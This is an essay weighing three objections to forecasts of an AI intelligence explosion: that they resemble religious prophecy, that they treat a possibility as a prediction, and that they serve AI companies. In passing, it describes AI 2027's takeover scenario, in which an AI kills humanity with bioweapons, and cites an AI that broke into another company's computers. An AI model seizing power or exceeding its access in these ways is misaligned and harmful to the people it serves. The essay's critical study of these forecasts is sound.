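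The "chosen group" can mean those who foresee the event or those who survive it. For Lindsey they are the same people, because Christ takes believers away for believing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, those who foresee the event die with everyone else. Thelot argues that the elect have returned as an elite who can afford to upload their minds or leave the planet, and names Altman, Musk, Bostrom and Kurzweil as the visionaries behind this future, but the essay quotes no passage in which any of them wants to exclude others. Thelot has a better case for casting the researcher who works out how to give AI human values as the saviour, though experts have this role in most accounts of a technical danger.

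Ruin also differs from judgement. In Revelation God separates the righteous from the wicked, but Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable kills people regardless of how they have lived. Moravec warned that "superintelligence is not perfection". Broderick (2012), who writes sympathetically about the singularity, compared what might lie beyond it to the angels in Rilke's poetry, which are so far above humans that their embrace would kill.

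People notice the date first. Lindsey relied on a verse in which Jesus says that "this generation" will see the end. He counted from the founding of Israel in 1948 and allowed about forty years. Kurzweil, who will be 97 in 2045, takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day in the hope of living until then. But a deadline is not typical of Christianity as a whole. Rick Warren, an evangelical author whose books have sold more widely than most, calls speculation about the timing of Christ's return futile. Similarly, Geraci reports that most contributors to a 2008 special issue on the singularity, in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, thought that a machine could match the brain but that this was centuries away.

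### Novelists who made the joke

Ken MacLeod's contemptuous phrase "the Rapture for nerds" compares the singularity to a religious event, but in his novel *The Cassini Division* the nerds did leave their bodies and become something greater. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, summarises the plot, in which a military force protects humanity from godlike post-humans whose aims it cannot understand, and plans to attack them first. In a passage that *Salon* printed as *The downloadable boy* (MacLeod, 1999), the narrator accuses a teenager of wanting to live in a dream world, then admits that the accusation lacks conviction because the narrator is dreaming at the time. The economist Robin Hanson read the book as an attack on people with his own views. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Hanson (2000) told a mailing list, "People like us are clearly the bad guys". The novel takes for granted that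 such a transformation could happen, and is about whether it would be good.

Readers of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) assumed that he believed in the singularity. He corrected them in June 2011 in an essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*, which survives in a copy on CodeProject. He wrote that he could not prove any of the three ideas he discussed false, but he thought their prospects were poor.

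Stross argued that superintelligent AI is unlikely because developing it would first require an AI equivalent to a human, which nobody has much reason to build. Human intelligence evolved to help primates survive. People who pay for a machine want work from it, so they will leave out the laziness, the unstable moods and the private motives. Stross expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Experiments on conscious programs would also raise the question of whether switching one off was murder, and governments might restrict such experiments.

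Stross argued that uploading might work but would probably disappoint. It would contradict the doctrine of an immortal soul and provoke a religious war before it became common. A mind that evolved inside a body would also fare badly without one. Stross quoted Moravec himself, who compared an uploaded human among artificial minds to a deep-sea diver plodding along in a troupe of acrobatic dolphins.

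Stross's third target was the simulation argument, Bostrom's case that we may already be living in a computer simulation run by our descendants. He doubted that anyone capable of this would bother simulating ancestors as primitive as us. He also saw no way to test the claim from the inside, though he thought it would make a good framework for a high-tech religion. He concluded that it is unwise to live on the assumption that any of these things will arrive within one's lifetime.

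Stross's remarks on the soul complicate Geraci's account. Geraci calls Moravec and Kurzweil dualists because they prize the mind and treat the body as a burden. Stross says that only a crude dualist would dismiss uploading as obviously impossible, since uploading requires the mind to be something physical that a machine can copy. Geraci is using the word to describe what people value, while Stross is using it to describe what they think minds are made of. Even so, uploading is the part of Kurzweil's forecast that most resembles heaven, and it rests on the premise that there is no soul.

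Hanson replied in *Stross on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the essay was strong on emotion but weak on argument. Most thoughtful supporters, he said, would agree that designers will leave human failings out of their machines and that unmodified uploads will not compete well in the long run. In his view, Stross had answered none of the important questions, which were when AI would appear, how fast it would improve, whether the growth would be concentrated in one place and how much faster the world economy would grow. Hanson also thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, and Stross had linked approvingly to his post explaining why, but he wanted Stross to argue about the forecast itself instead of the people who liked it.

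Hanson's criticism of Stross's argument about AI is fair. A machine doesn't need moods or motives to be good at designing other machines, and a company that wants a useful servant may well want one that does AI research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. One reader commented under Stross's essay that he knew half a dozen people who would build a machine with a will of its own tomorrow if they could, and that he was one of them. Stross also gave some ground in a comment that one of Hanson's readers quoted. He said he was not convinced that the singularity would never happen, but he was "deathly tired" of fans who demanded to know exactly when they could upload.

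Stross and Cory Doctorow later published *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel with a literal day of judgement. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, a Welsh potter who dislikes technology has to testify before a galactic tribunal that is considering whether to eliminate everyone who still has a body. Doctorow wrote in an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website that his singularity stories are to serious forecasting what romance novels are to love. Geraci argues that such novels spread the idea anyway, because readers come away finding uploaded minds familiar even though the novelists look for what could go wrong.

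### From a joke to a cult

The science journalist John Horgan also laughed at the singularity at first. In 2008 he debated Kurzweil before hundreds of enthusiasts at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, and he thought of them as a harmless cult for people too clever to worship God. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) says that the idea now scares him. He cites ChatGPT, which he admits took him by surprise, and the closeness of AI billionaires to President Trump. Much of his fear concerns the billionaires' money and power, which would worry him even if their beliefs were not religious.

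Horgan argues against the forecast itself by claiming that science has made no breakthrough against cancer or mental illness since 2008 and still cannot explain how brains produce minds. If he is right, this counts against Kurzweil, who expects progress to accelerate across technology as a whole, but it does little to weaken Good's argument, which requires progress only in the design of intelligent machines. AI could improve quickly even if medicine did not.

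Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, looked for examples of actual worship. In 2017 Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, said that AI would "effectively be a god", and he registered a church called Way of the Future with the US tax authorities. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein reports that Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and announced its return in 2023, claiming a couple of thousand participants. Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the singularity and the Christian resurrection of the dead as the same thing.

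Epstein's example of judgement is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on the forum LessWrong. In it, a future AI whose goal is to exist as early as possible might torture everyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it, so that the threat would make people start work now. This punishment is much closer to hell than anything in Good or Chalmers. Epstein calls the thought experiment more influential than Levandowski's church, but he gives no number of believers. On its reception, he reports mainly that Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the subject because it had distressed some readers. Epstein's cases show that a few people do treat AI as a god, but they took up a forecast that Good had made decades earlier on other grounds.

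### Where the comparison breaks down

Defenders answer that the forecast involves no supernatural agent, only machines that engineers build and that obey the laws of physics. In his essay *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky recalled that as a child he believed God would step in before things became too horrible. He now thinks nothing limits how horrible things can become, and much of his alarm about AI follows from this. Geraci can reply that he doesn't define religion by the supernatural. He borrows a definition from the historian David Chidester, who calls religion the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Kurzweil's forecast easily fits that definition, but the definition is so broad that a novel about a robot might fit it too. Geraci's better point is that Kurzweil, like the prophets, presents the outcome as inevitable. However, a trend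 in computing can stop, and Vinge listed the conditions under which his own forecast would fail.

A second reply is that many people who expect superintelligence expect it to kill them. Fear of death may explain why someone would want to believe Kurzweil, but it is harder to see what comfort anyone gets from Yudkowsky and Soares. The scholar Beth Singler, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that anxiety lies behind both the hope and the fear. That may be true of the people involved, but it is too broad a test for religion, because if comforting and terrifying forecasts both count as religious, then every forecast about superintelligence does.

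Measurement can also prove the forecast wrong, and parts of it have already failed. Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes, doesn't seem to have worked out. But a date alone doesn't distinguish a forecast from a prophecy, because Lindsey's prophecy had one too, and his forty years ran out in about 1988. Lindsey agreed that the test of a prophecy is its record, but the record he offered was a set of ancient prophecies that he believed the life of Jesus had fulfilled. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead graded their own forecast against later events and moved their dates.

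Shermer also mocked the moving dates in *In the Year 9595*, predicting that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". His criticism applies to any forecaster who postpones the event without saying what would make him give up the prediction. It doesn't apply to Vinge, who set himself a limit of 2030. Measurements can test how fast machines improve, but no benchmark could establish whether a simulation of Kurzweil's father would be his father.

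## The objection that a possibility is being treated as a prediction

Another objection, which doesn't depend on the comparison with religion, is that forecasters of the singularity establish that something could happen and then talk as if it will. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, described in *If and Then* (2007) how this shift can happen within a single sentence. His main target was the debate about implants and other technologies that might one day remove human limits. AI was only one of his examples, but the criticism applies to the singularity with little change.

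### How an "if" disappears

Nordmann describes an "if-and-then" statement as one that begins with a technology people might develop and ends with a consequence that seems to need attention now. In his AI example, if machines come to act more and more on their own, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. The claim about machines is a guess, but anyone who joins the discussion about how to punish them has accepted it without examining it.

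Nordmann accepts conditional statements in themselves. He grants that if people could conquer ageing, they would face the question of whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. He objects that campaigners shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder. The shortened claim omits the chance that the research will succeed, although the accusation depends on it.

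Graphs can have the same effect. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Patients had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute four years later. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", according to the draft, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. But many curves pass through two points. If the rate had kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, patients would have reached about 173 bits, or some four words, a minute in 2020, whereas if it had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, they would have reached about 36,000 words a minute.

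In Nordmann's view, no existing trend led from picking out letters to transmitting thoughts, because the two are different things and scientists could not say what a thought is in the brain. He was equally unimpressed by Kurzweil's curves, which extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to all of technology. Chip companies helped to make Moore's law true by using it as a plan, but nobody has a plan like that for history as a whole.

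He also separates what the laws of nature allow from what engineers can build. Chalmers's argument from brain simulation needs a claim of each kind: that the brain obeys natural laws, and that people will one day simulate it closely enough. Most of the uncertainty is in the second claim, which is about engineering.

Nordmann accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. He quotes a passage in which Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that it is therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann compares this with creationists who say that if biologists can't prove evolution absolutely, schools should teach creationism as one more unproven theory. The comparison is harsh, since Bostrom asked people only to consider a possibility. But the reason Bostrom gave in that passage was that nobody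 could rule it out, which is also true of a great many other possibilities.

Defenders of such caution usually argue that a bad enough outcome is worth preparing for even if it is unlikely, just as people insure their houses without predicting a fire. Nordmann replies that ethical concern is scarce, and that attention to incredible futures takes it away from technologies that are already changing lives. Both points are sound, but they support opposite conclusions. Choosing between them requires at least a rough idea of how likely the outcome is, which is lost when "if this happens" is shortened to "this will happen".

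Nordmann contrasts all this with global warming. If current trends continue, he says, the Netherlands will be under water within decades. People responded by asking whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and what could stop it, not by working out an ethics for life under water. In 2007 this contrast was a strong objection to worrying about AI, because no machine did anything much like AI research. By 2026 researchers could study systems that wrote code and had, in the Hugging Face case, broken into another company's computers. People worried about AI can now start from present conditions, as Nordmann wanted. His doubt about the spelling devices still applies to the later parts of the forecast, because a trend in what AI does today may not lead to a machine that outdoes people at everything.

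Forecasters differ in how well they state the conditions on their forecasts. Chalmers attached "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. Yudkowsky and Soares put the condition in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Altman stated no condition when he said that we are in the singularity now.

### Good's machine and Anselm's God

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related charge against Good in a New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He began with St Anselm of Canterbury, who argued in the eleventh century that God is by definition the greatest being we can imagine. A God who doesn't exist would be less great than one who does, so God must exist. Some critics of this ontological argument reply that you can't define a being into existence. Chiang thought that readers of Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine were making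 the same mistake.

Some of them have invited the charge. An article on Gizmodo introduces Good's famous passage as "a simple and elegant proof". If it is a proof, it should be possible to write out the steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. (This is the definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than any person.
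4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. Therefore that machine could design a better one than itself.

The third line follows from the first two, so the definition supports part of the argument. The fifth is less secure. Good compared his machine with any man, however clever, but thousands of people working together might build it, and a machine that outperforms each of them individually might not outperform the group. (Running many copies of it could close this gap.) A better designer might also produce the same design sooner rather than a better one. Even if the fifth line holds, an explosion requires the gains to continue through many generations, an assumption that Chalmers later spelled out as his proportionality thesis.

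None of the five lines includes the claim that an ultraintelligent machine will ever exist. Good argued for that separately, whereas Anselm tried to derive existence from the definition itself. Much of Good's paper is about how one might build such a machine, using artificial neural networks and a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. His date was wrong, but a wrong estimate is a different fault from Anselm's. Good also wasn't inclined to settle questions of existence by definition. According to Gizmodo's article, as a follower of Bayesian statistics, in which people revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, he gave even God's existence a small positive probability. If he had started from zero, no evidence could have changed his mind.

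The comparison is therefore a fair criticism of people who quote the passage by itself and treat the question as settled, but not of Good's whole paper or of Chalmers, who gives separate reasons for thinking that people can build AI. Chiang did not claim to have proved an intelligence explosion impossible, and he doubted that anybody could. He said that critics of Anselm need not prove that there is no God, only that Anselm's argument gives no good reason to believe in one.

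He argued that if making oneself more intelligent were like solving a set of puzzles, we should find successes at the low end, where the puzzles are easiest, but he saw no strong evidence of people who had done it. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people can't rewrite their own brains, while programmers can rewrite or replace a program. Chiang's example from computing comes closer to Good's loop. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run, and some compilers also make the resulting programs faster. Programmers can feed such a compiler its own source code and get back a faster version of the compiler. Doing this again produces the same compiler, so any further improvement has to come from a person with a new idea.

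The compiler example shows that a program can improve itself without starting a runaway process. It does not refute Good, because his machine could by definition have new ideas and a compiler cannot. Chiang thought the real case of self-improvement was human civilisation, in which many people build on one another's inventions. He expected innovation to keep speeding up without any machine that designs its successor.

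### Chains and routes

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objects to the length of the argument. He wrote that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with approval. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026), a *Reason* magazine review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise calls their case a "daisy chain" and says their extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

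Arithmetic supports the complaint. If a forecast needs ten things to happen, and each has a 90 per cent chance once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. At 80 per cent a step it falls to about 11 per cent, and at 50 per cent to about one in a thousand. Somebody who gave every step 80 per cent could easily mistake the conclusion for a likely one.

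People are bad at noticing that adding events to a story cannot make it more likely, because detail makes the story more convincing. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although every future that contains both events also contains the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

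The "race" ending of AI 2027 is very detailed. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens by quoting the passage in which an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. As a prediction, this would be false if any detail were wrong, even the number of weapons. But AI 2027 never claimed that events would follow the text so closely, and showing that they won't tells us very little about whether AI could kill everyone in some other way. For the same reason, a critic who multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps gets the probability of that scenario alone.

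The multiplication can also mislead when people estimate each step in isolation. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming an even chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth is better than even. The same may be true of AI. If machines take over most AI research, many doubts about their abilities will have proved mistaken, and the later steps will be more likely than they seem now. If ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, all depended on a single fact, either all or none of them would happen, so the chance of all ten would be 80 per cent rather than 11.

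Some people who take the danger seriously have estimated how likely it is. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI before 2070 into six premises. He gave them probabilities between 40 and 95 per cent and multiplied these to get about 5 per cent overall, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. Readers who disagree with his estimate can say which of the six probabilities they would change.

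Defenders also answer that there may be several routes to superhuman intelligence, and only one has to work. Vinge listed four. If a route has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, it has about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding, but with three such independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 29 per cent. Real routes are rarely independent, however. Most of them need governments to allow the research and investors to keep paying for it, and all of them depend on minds much better than human ones being possible. If the three routes differ in their first five steps and share the last five, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 23 per cent.

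So the arithmetic counts against anyone whose confidence depends on one particular story, and against anyone who dismisses the whole forecast because one story is improbable. The result depends mostly on the probability of each step, and one step has drawn more philosophical criticism than the others.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Good's argument, and most of the forecasts derived from it, rank minds by intelligence and then extend the ranking past humans. Many critics think no such ranking exists. Kevin Kelly, one of the founders of *WIRED*, wrote *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) for the magazine in reply to people who kept asking him whether superhuman AI would take all the jobs and wipe out humanity. He found five assumptions in the prediction and said they might turn out to be true, but there was no evidence for them so far. The last column of the table below compares each assumption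 with what Good's loop requires.

| Assumption | Kelly's objection | Does Good's loop need it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing | No, only that machines get better at designing AI |
| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI will not be either | Not for the loop, but a machine good only at designing AI would change little else |
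| Computers can reproduce human intelligence | Cost will limit how closely they can imitate living tissue | No, a machine could do AI research in its own way |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Nothing else in nature is known to be infinite | No, the limit only has to lie far above human ability |
| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Thinking is not enough, because experiments take time | Partly, since AI research needs experiments too |

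Kelly's objection about dimensions is the most important of the five. A squirrel can remember where it buried more nuts than any person could, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician, but it makes little sense to ask which of the two is more intelligent. Chalmers had anticipated this objection with the version of his argument that doesn't depend on measuring intelligence. The loop still works in that version, but its consequences are uncertain, because somebody has to show which other abilities will improve along with the ability to design AI.

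The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay from September 2026, quotes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns limited experience into skill at new tasks. A system can do very well on a task because its makers trained it on millions of similar ones, so its performance shows little about how it would handle an unfamiliar task. In a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on the body and surroundings it develops in. He doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus would survive more than a few days on the sea floor. This argument is a good reason to doubt that intelligence is an all-purpose power. It is less reassuring about AI research, because the surroundings there are code,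 data and chips, which suit a machine well.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, challenged the idea of a self-improvement loop by distinguishing being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A program could be superb at translation without being able to build a better translator. He also argued that speed is no substitute for intelligence, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still not play chess. Vinge had used a speeded-up dog to make the same point in 1993. Walsh accepts that AI may reach or pass human ability, but thinks this could happen through the ordinary work of human researchers, without any runaway. His distinction is a fair test of Good's argument, but a machine that did AI research well would pass it, because its task would be to improve AI.

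*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* connects these objections to the charge that a possibility is being treated as a prediction. Bostrom once compared humanity's position after superintelligence with that of gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do. According to Notes from the Circus, podcast guests repeat the comparison without saying what the machine could do, or how this would give it power over people who resisted. They treat getting better at a task as being smarter, and being smarter as having goals of one's own, until "several separate claims have been compressed into a comparative adjective". A listener who hears only "smarter" will not think to put a probability on each step.

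### Pinker and Alexander

The dispute about intelligence reached a wide audience in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Scott Alexander, the blogger who had helped write AI 2027, challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, which the magazine *Quillette* published six days later. He described formal debates as a spectator sport that rewards clever remarks, and he apologised for any unintended offence. But he still thought most of the doom scenarios preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

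Alexander answered on his blog and quoted Pinker's first argument in full. Pinker had written that the scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, which rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and then to an omniscient superintelligence. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

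Alexander replied that his argument didn't need so strong a claim. In any ordinary sense, OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its GPT-3, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. If this continues, the models will pass humans at some point. He pointed out that Pinker had doubted such progress at several earlier stages, and he offered three kinds of evidence that intelligence behaves enough like a single quantity for his argument to work.

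Pinker has himself written about the evidence from people, which is that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call the common element *g*. Hanania, a commentator who published his emails with Pinker, had suggested that arguments over *g* primed people to imagine a single scale for all species and machines. Alexander thinks the scale is real. He cites studies that found a similar common factor in rats, primates and birds, and others that compare species. He suggests that it may largely reflect the number of neurons.

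His evidence about machines is more relevant. He reports that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also likens the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability, to an IQ. If abilities were as separate as Kelly suggests with his squirrel and calculator, a model that was better at programming would not usually also be better at trivia and grammar.

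An 80 per cent share of the variance is high, but it still leaves typical errors of about 45 per cent of the spread among models, because variance is measured in squares and the square root of the unexplained 0.2 is about 0.45. The share also depends on which models the researchers compare. In a group ranging from toddlers to adults, one factor would explain most of the differences in height, vocabulary and running speed, because adults are ahead on all three. Among adults alone, it would explain far less. Comparing models that range from small and old to large and new could produce a strong factor in the same way.

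This is still good evidence that later models will be better than earlier ones at most things, but it is much weaker evidence about how models compare with people. The factor describes how models differ from each other, just as *g* describes how people differ from each other, and neither places people and models on a common scale. Alexander concedes as much when he accepts that AI is "spiky", better than humans at many things and worse at others. He answers that if every ability keeps rising, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level. He also accepts that progress will level off at some point, but says that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this just before machines reach human level.

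Nordmann might say that Alexander shifts the burden of proof again, since he asks the sceptic to say where the ceiling is. But Alexander offers more evidence than Bostrom did in the passage Nordmann attacked. He starts from a measured trend in existing systems and asks why it should stop, much as people did with global warming. However, he extrapolates general improvement, and the trend alone doesn't show that this improvement will become self-reinforcing.

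Alexander also recalled a joke paper from 2017, in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has many dimensions, and some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, so they called the word "larger" confused. Yet a cruise ship is obviously larger than a person. The joke is a good answer to the claim that many dimensions make comparison impossible. But the ship is far ahead on every dimension that matters, and whether AI will be that far ahead of humans is in dispute. The joke also doesn't address Pinker's point about knowledge, because a machine that reasoned better than any scientist would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

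Pinker has made concessions too. He admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report based on an article in The Decoder. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. His remaining disagreement with Alexander is more about whether AI could kill everyone than about whether it is dangerous.

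Pinker cites two of Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, one in five and one in three. Someone who says "one in five" hasn't mistaken a possibility for a certainty, so Nordmann's charge in its simplest form doesn't apply. Shermer (2026), introducing a later interview with Pinker in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, asks where such precise-sounding estimates come from. They are judgements, and there is no table of past extinctions to check them against. Even so, someone who thought one in five was roughly right could justify drastic precautions without predicting extinction. If the chance were one in a million, Nordmann's worry about wasted attention would be hard to answer.

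In his open letter, Pinker said that he shared Alexander's liking for bets, but that people should bet on predictions they can verify. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction. The two men could bet on whether the next model to lead in programming will also lead in chemistry and law, and the result would be evidence about whether intelligence is one quantity.

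## The objection that the story serves the companies that tell it

Companies that build AI have a lot of money at stake in whether people believe in an intelligence explosion, because investors will pay more for a share of a future superintelligence than for a share of a software business. Several critics therefore ask who profits from that belief.

James O'Sullivan gives the fullest version of this objection in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay that the magazine Noema published in December 2025. O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the warnings of Altman and Musk "politics masked as predictions". He thinks the story makes AI products seem more valuable and their makers seem like the only people fit to control them. He also thinks it makes the technology look inevitable and draws attention away from the harm that AI already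 does.

### How companies could profit from the story

Investors usually value a company by what they expect it to earn. O'Sullivan says that if a company is building humanity's last invention, expected earnings may no longer seem to matter. He thinks this explains why Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and why some estimates put OpenAI's value at $500 billion even though AI companies had yet to show that they could support themselves.

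The prospect of superintelligence can raise a company's value even if investors think it unlikely. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion as an ordinary software business, and an investor gives it a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth $10 trillion. Its expected value is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000, or $595 billion, and more than four-fifths of this comes from the unlikely outcome. Persuading the investor that the chance is 6 per cent adds another $99 billion.

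Warnings of catastrophe can have the same effect, because a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna distinguish "doomers", who fear superintelligence, from "boosters", who look forward to it. A 2025 net.wars review, also titled *The AI Con*, reports that Bender and Hanna consider the two groups essentially alike. An essay in Prospect agrees, because both groups proclaim the technology's "awesome power".

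The danger also makes the companies seem indispensable. O'Sullivan says they have presented themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires a lot of capital, little regulation and few people making decisions. Each company can justify its own speed by pointing to a rival that might be less careful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, instead compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse against an army that is cutting down his forest. O'Sullivan could answer that Anthropic is helping to create the danger that these institutions are slow to address.

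Journalists tend to defer to the people who make AI. In September 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent. The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." *Prospect* complains that interviewers rarely ask where such claims come from, and quotes Bender's view that society needs "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the companies' power. People who build AI know things that outsiders can't see, such as how unreleased models behave, but this doesn't make them experts on labour law or on how a government would handle a crisis.

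The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a related charge in a 2024 paper. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, says that the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what people do intellectually, uses the language of safety to evade accountability. Part of their reasoning in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, according to Jaiswal (2025), is that nobody can build a safe system whose applications are undefined. A regulator can check whether a program for sorting job applications treats applicants fairly, but it is much harder to say what tests a machine intended for everything would have to pass.

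Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, through a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL. The first letter stands for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label is informative. The point about testing would hold even if Gebru and Torres were wrong about this history.

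### Inevitability and present harms

O'Sullivan observes that people have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. He thinks this time frame is convenient because it is near enough to justify immediate investment but far enough away to put off accountability. He adds that executives who say nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us".

The dates have changed more than he suggests. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), the science journalist Adam Becker recalls Altman saying earlier that year that he expected AGI within about four years. Companies can't put off accountability for long with a deadline that close, although Becker predicts that they will simply announce that AGI has arrived.

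O'Sullivan also argues that the prophecy is self-fulfilling. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers go where the money is, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions. Other kinds of AI research are left short of money and people. He is probably right about much of this, but if belief in an intelligence explosion pays for the chips and researchers it would need, the belief makes the event more likely, whatever the motives of those who spread it. His argument is much stronger against the claim that nobody can stop AI, because investors and governments could make other choices.

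O'Sullivan says that governments concentrate on hypothetical future systems rather than on the people AI already affects. He points to Amazon's warehouses, where software sets workers' routes and monitors their breaks. He also points to content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them. Many of them suffer psychological harm. As evidence of where governments focus, he cites a US executive order that placed its strictest obligations on very large models, a British task force on extreme risks, and a section of the European Union's AI Act.

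This evidence is mixed. President Trump had revoked the executive order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared, and O'Sullivan says that the European law attempts to regulate present harms. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, makes a more careful version of the argument in Prospect. He warns that people who build regulations around a "future fantasy" will neglect the hard work of governing the technology they already have. If legislators had time for only one of these, focusing on the future would be a bad choice, but experiments can test whether fear of extinction makes people care less about present harms.

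The conflict is clearer over energy. Eye quotes Bender and Hanna as saying that people who worry about humanity's future should be working to cut carbon emissions, yet the industry is rushing to build larger models that use more power. Becker says Altman has proposed building a superintelligence and asking it for three things that would solve climate change. Becker also cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said the world would miss its climate targets anyway and should use the energy to reach AGI sooner. Becker replies that most of the technology for dealing with climate change already exists and that the obstacle is political. A company that needs more power stations benefits if people accept Schmidt's reasoning, and they can accept it only if they expect superintelligence soon.

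### Whether anyone has to be lying

Most critics who make the argument from interest don't accuse executives of promoting a story they secretly disbelieve. Becker calls the billionaires "true believers" and thinks their worldview convinces them that whatever makes them richer is also good for humanity. According to Kirkus Reviews, he calls this view "the ideology of technological salvation". The essay in Prospect similarly says that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it.

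O'Sullivan adds an explanation that doesn't involve self-deception. He describes how donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculating the effects of each choice, funded research on the dangers of AI, and how members of the movement took jobs in government and at the AI companies. An idea can spread this way because the people who hold it get grants and jobs, even if they are all sincere.

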